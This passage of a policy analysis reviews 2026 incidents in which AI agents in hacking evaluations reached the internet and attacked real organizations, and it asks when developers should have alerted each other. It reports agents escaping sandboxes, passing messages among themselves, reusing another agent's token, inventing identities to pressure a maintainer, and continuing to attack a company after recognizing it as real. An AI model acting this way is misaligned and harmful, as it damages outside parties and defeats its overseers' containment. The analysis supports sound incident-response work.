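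These events were easy to miss. The first three break-ins occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of those six.

### The UK institute, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The activity began on July 25. The institute noticed it on July 28, contained it within about an hour and has found no resulting harm.

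The institute told OpenAI about its part on August 3 and published the next day. On August 4 OpenAI (2026) disclosed another incident. Irregular had told the company on July 29 that OpenAI models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company after an error by a testing partner, according to Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*.

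Google did not confirm until September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google had known about the incidents since the end of July but thought they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

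### One supplier, but more than one fault

Irregular is a small company in Tel Aviv that tests the hacking abilities of AI models. In early August it attributed the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In September it said the same about the Google case. This is good evidence of a common cause, because Irregular ran the tests and had little to gain from linking itself to more break-ins.

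Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each describe an exercise in which a fictional target shared its name with a real company or website. All three may have attacked the same organization, but the public accounts don't name the victims. Someone who knows the names could check this quickly.

Accounts of the fault differ. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the connection open. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that the company had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies weren't fully aligned on procedures for tests that typically did have internet access. Irregular could fix a single wrong setting for every client at once, but if the companies had misunderstood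 what Irregular was providing, each also needed to check its own arrangements.

The Hugging Face attack came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown flaw, while Claude used a connection that was already open. The UK institute's agents were allowed to use the internet, but not to attack anyone.

| Cases | How the models got online | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
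| Hugging Face | An unknown flaw in Artifactory | OpenAI |
| Irregular's tests of Claude, Gemini and models from OpenAI and Meta | A connection left open by mistake | Irregular, or each developer for its own tests |
| The UK institute's test | The institute allowed it | The institute |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single misconfigured environment is evidence about how companies manage suppliers, whereas four companies independently losing control of their models would be evidence about what models can do. This is a fair account of how the models in Irregular's tests got online, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognized as real, and it doesn't cover Hugging Face.

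In the UK case, one developer's agent also helped another's in a small way when it left an access token in public view and GPT-5.6 Sol reused it. The institute's figures imply that the other agent was Anthropic's. Neither developer was running the test, so neither was in a good position to see the connection.

### What people knew at each date

The table covers three grounds for a joint response: several affected providers, a shared vulnerability, and a cascade. The fourth, a legal or public-interest demand, must be considered separately.

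| Date | What people knew | Who knew | Ground met |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents were leaving each other messages and getting online without permission | A team at OpenAI | None yet |
| July 6 | Agents had taken over Artifactory through an unknown flaw | OpenAI, which told JFrog about the flaw | Shared vulnerability, if other developers used Artifactory |
| July 16 | An unidentified agent had broken into Hugging Face | The public | Possible cascade |
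| July 21 | The agents were OpenAI's | The public | Shared vulnerability and possible cascade |
| July 24 | Claude had broken into three organizations from Irregular's environment | Anthropic | Shared vulnerability; probably several providers |
| July 29 | Models from at least two developers had broken out of the same environment | Irregular | Several providers, with a common cause |
| August 4 | Agents from two developers had attacked outsiders in a UK test | The public | None that required a joint response |

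The cascade ground plausibly applied on July 16 because the attackers had obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system, and dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face could replace its own credentials, but others had to cancel some of the keys to outside services. By July 21 the danger was lower because OpenAI had stopped the tests and identified most of what its agents had used.

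The malicious package from Mythos 5 was a cascade on a smaller scale. It spread from PyPI, a public registry, to 15 systems, and from one of those into the rest of a company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems removed the package long before Anthropic understood what had happened, but the stolen credentials still needed attention.

The UK test didn't call for a joint response, though counting providers would suggest it did. Two developers' models misbehaved, but the institute ran every agent and could switch them all off. Anthropic and OpenAI needed to know what their models had done, so an alert was enough.

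The threshold of "two or more providers within 72 hours" also does badly. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, and Anthropic found its first suspicious transcripts on July 23, so whether the discoveries met the threshold depends on the hour. If they did, the rule would have grouped two incidents with different causes. The companies would have had a good reason to talk to each other, but not the one the rule is based on. Measured by when the incidents happened, the rule would not have been triggered, because the first Claude break-in and the Hugging Face attack were about six months apart.

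No date clearly meets the fourth ground. No law required the companies to act together, and none of the known break-ins endangered lives or essential services. But by August there was a reasonable public-interest case for a joint explanation, because three AI companies and their supplier were describing the same fault in different words. Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients, and Google's case was still secret.

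### The earliest defensible dates

An alert was defensible on July 6. OpenAI knew that agents had taken over Artifactory, a JFrog product, and it considered the flaw serious enough to report to JFrog. Other AI developers that used Artifactory for the same purpose could have had the same problem. An alert needed to include only the product's name, the fact that agents had exploited it during a hacking test, and advice to check the logs for contact with the internet.

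OpenAI didn't need to understand the cause of the takeover to send an alert. The leaders responsible for incident response knew about it, though according to the technical report they were not aware of the agents' message board or its significance. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

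For people outside OpenAI, the earliest date was July 16. Hugging Face's announcement was enough for every large developer to ask whether the agent was its own. Each company could have checked its outgoing traffic from the days of the attack for contact with Hugging Face.

Full activation was defensible on July 24. By then, Anthropic knew that an outside supplier's environment had been open to the internet for months. Few companies do this kind of work, so Anthropic's competitors were probably using the same supplier, and their tests might still have been running. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced an escape by a different route. Two leading developers had now failed to contain their models, so the chance that a third had the same problem was surely well above the roughly 3% required under the earlier invented figures.

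In a reasonable response, Irregular would have closed the connection, all of its clients would have searched their logs, and developers and testers would have suspended similar hacking tests for a few days while they checked that their environments were sealed.

The case for going beyond an alert is weaker than it looks, though. Irregular could close the connection for everyone without help from competitors, and after that, one developer's slow search of its logs did not put the others at risk. The best argument for a joint response is that on July 24 nobody knew whether Irregular's fault was the only one. If the companies had activated a joint response that day, they could probably have returned to an alert within a week, after checking their other test environments.

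July 21 is harder to judge. The breach was severe, and OpenAI's models had used flaws in a widely available product. But OpenAI had already stopped the tests, told JFrog and contacted Hugging Face. Without evidence that a second developer had a problem, an alert was the better choice.

### Counting near misses, or waiting for harm

The dates change a good deal with the wording of the rule.

| What the rule requires | Alert | Full activation |
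|---|---|---|
| A breach of limits that other organizations may share | July 6 | July 24 |
| As above, but near misses and other early signs also count | May 26 | July 24 |
| Confirmed harm outside the company | July 16 | July 29 |
| Death, injury or catastrophic damage | Never | Never |

The failed attempt on May 8 was a near miss, but nobody noticed it at the time. Staff saw no sign of the activity until May 26, after agents had already reached the internet. Counting near misses would therefore have brought the alert forward by almost six weeks, but only if the team that saw the activity had reported it.

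It would also have produced a huge number of other alerts. At the earlier invented figure of $50,000 per alert, sending one for each of 20,000 unusual episodes would cost $1 billion. A narrower condition would work better, such as alerting whenever an agent reaches the internet from an environment that is supposed to be closed. That would have covered the activity on May 26 and a separate case in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described that case the day before its admission about Hugging Face.

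Near misses do not change the date of full activation. OpenAI's early signs showed a problem at one company, and more such signs could not have revealed that Irregular's environment was open. Someone had to search the logs of Irregular's tests to find that out.

Requiring confirmed harm would have delayed the alert by ten days, until after the attack on Hugging Face, which an alert might have helped prevent. Full activation would not have happened until July 29, when Irregular knew that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real systems. By then the UK institute's test had already gone wrong and ended.

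### What the companies did instead

Each company investigated its own models. Anthropic searched its transcripts, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems, and Irregular audited its tests. Anthropic later paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, according to Gizmodo. The only request to the whole industry was a sentence in Anthropic's July 30 post encouraging other labs to look for similar cases.

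Most of the cooperation was between pairs of organizations. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's investigation, which produced a 23-page report by the end of July (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also worked with JFrog on patches. Anthropic worked with Irregular and the victims it could reach, and the UK institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. These arrangements were sensible, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help.

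The companies also brought in outsiders. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's findings, and METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behaved. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's cases, and the UK institute planned to use METR for its own review. An organization that looked at all three would be well placed to notice what they have in common, but a review that takes weeks can't help with containment.

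Irregular came closest to coordinating a response. It told the relevant developers in late July and was the only organization able to connect the cases at all four developers. But its position was awkward because it had caused the problem and the developers were its clients. On August 7 it declined to tell Martin whether any others were affected. Its duty of confidentiality may have left it no choice. That is a good reason for a joint agreement to require suppliers to give a neutral secretariat the names of all affected clients.

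There is no public sign that the Frontier Model Forum took part, although all four AI companies are members. Neither Anthropic's July 30 post nor OpenAI's August 4 post mentions it. OpenAI instead promised to bring together other AI labs, national institutes and independent evaluators "in the coming weeks". Members may have used the Forum's confidential channel without saying so, but no joint announcement followed, and Anthropic gave OpenAI's public disclosure as the reason for its search.

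### What a joint response might have changed

A joint response probably would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The best chance to prevent it was on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its tests, and OpenAI could have kept them off without anyone's help. An alert on July 6 might have led a competitor to ask whether the tests had stopped. That question would have put useful pressure on OpenAI, but one phone call might well not have prompted it.

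The companies might have identified the attacker sooner. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on July 17 but took three more days to connect their investigations. Hugging Face's evidence eventually included the name of one of OpenAI's servers, though the published timeline doesn't give the date Hugging Face found it. If an agreement had required developers to compare such details with a victim on the first day, the two companies might have found the match by July 17.

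Hugging Face could also have had better tools. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that safeguards on commercial models hindered its defense, and it had to analyze the attack with open models. OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions for defensive work. A joint plan could let any member grant a victim such access within hours. That speed would be valuable, since the agents needed less than 13 hours to take over several groups of servers.

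Anthropic identified the break-ins on Friday and told Irregular on Monday. Under a four-hour notification deadline, Irregular would have closed the connection about three days earlier, if it could fix the fault on the day it heard. No break-in from those three days has come to light, so the delay may have done no damage, but Anthropic couldn't have known that on Friday.

The UK test is the clearest missed opportunity. It began on July 25, the day after Anthropic learned that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while believing it was in a simulation. The institute was about to give the same model internet access with its cyber safeguards off. A direct warning could have led the institute to postpone the test or to tell the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

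It might also have made no difference. OpenAI's announcement had been public for four days when the institute went ahead with its usual settings. The institute has since admitted that it did not revisit its judgment about internet access quickly enough as models improved. A warning that named the model and the kind of test would have been harder to ignore, but it would have reached the institute only if the joint response had included testers as well as AI developers.

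Covino and colleagues recommend a standing body of this sort, an exchange in which major model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt offensive agents. They also recommend a common format for alerts and lasting identifiers for agents. The exchange would have been most useful between July 16 and July 20, when the victim had no reliable way to trace the agent.

### The argument that voluntary disclosure worked

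The companies moved fairly quickly once OpenAI went public, even without an activation rule. Anthropic found its cases within three days. Within fifteen days of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute had disclosed their own incidents, and OpenAI had disclosed a second one. Irregular had told the affected developers and said it had no open issues. A committee of competitors might have been slower, because its members could have spent those two weeks arguing about confidentiality.

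Publicity served part of the purpose of a joint response. Anthropic searched because it had read about OpenAI, and anyone else running similar tests could do the same, including developers outside the Forum. A confidential alert would have reached fewer organizations. If the companies had agreed to keep quiet until everyone had finished checking, the public would have learned about Hugging Face's attacker later. An activation rule should therefore not delay a company that wants to disclose its own incident, unless the details would help attackers exploit a flaw that has no patch.

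This is a good argument against replacing voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against adding a rule. Events moved quickly only after the damage at Hugging Face. Before that, OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for eight weeks, and Claude's first break-in had gone unnoticed for about six months. As Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said of the institute's case, "relying on detection alone after the fact" will not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

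Voluntary disclosure also depended on what each company thought the public ought to know. Anthropic and Google learned of very similar break-ins within about a week of each other, but Google disclosed its own 50 days after Anthropic did. The delay probably didn't put anyone in more danger, because Irregular had fixed the fault and Google had contacted the victims. But until September 18, outsiders trying to judge how far the problem had spread didn't know about one of the four developers.
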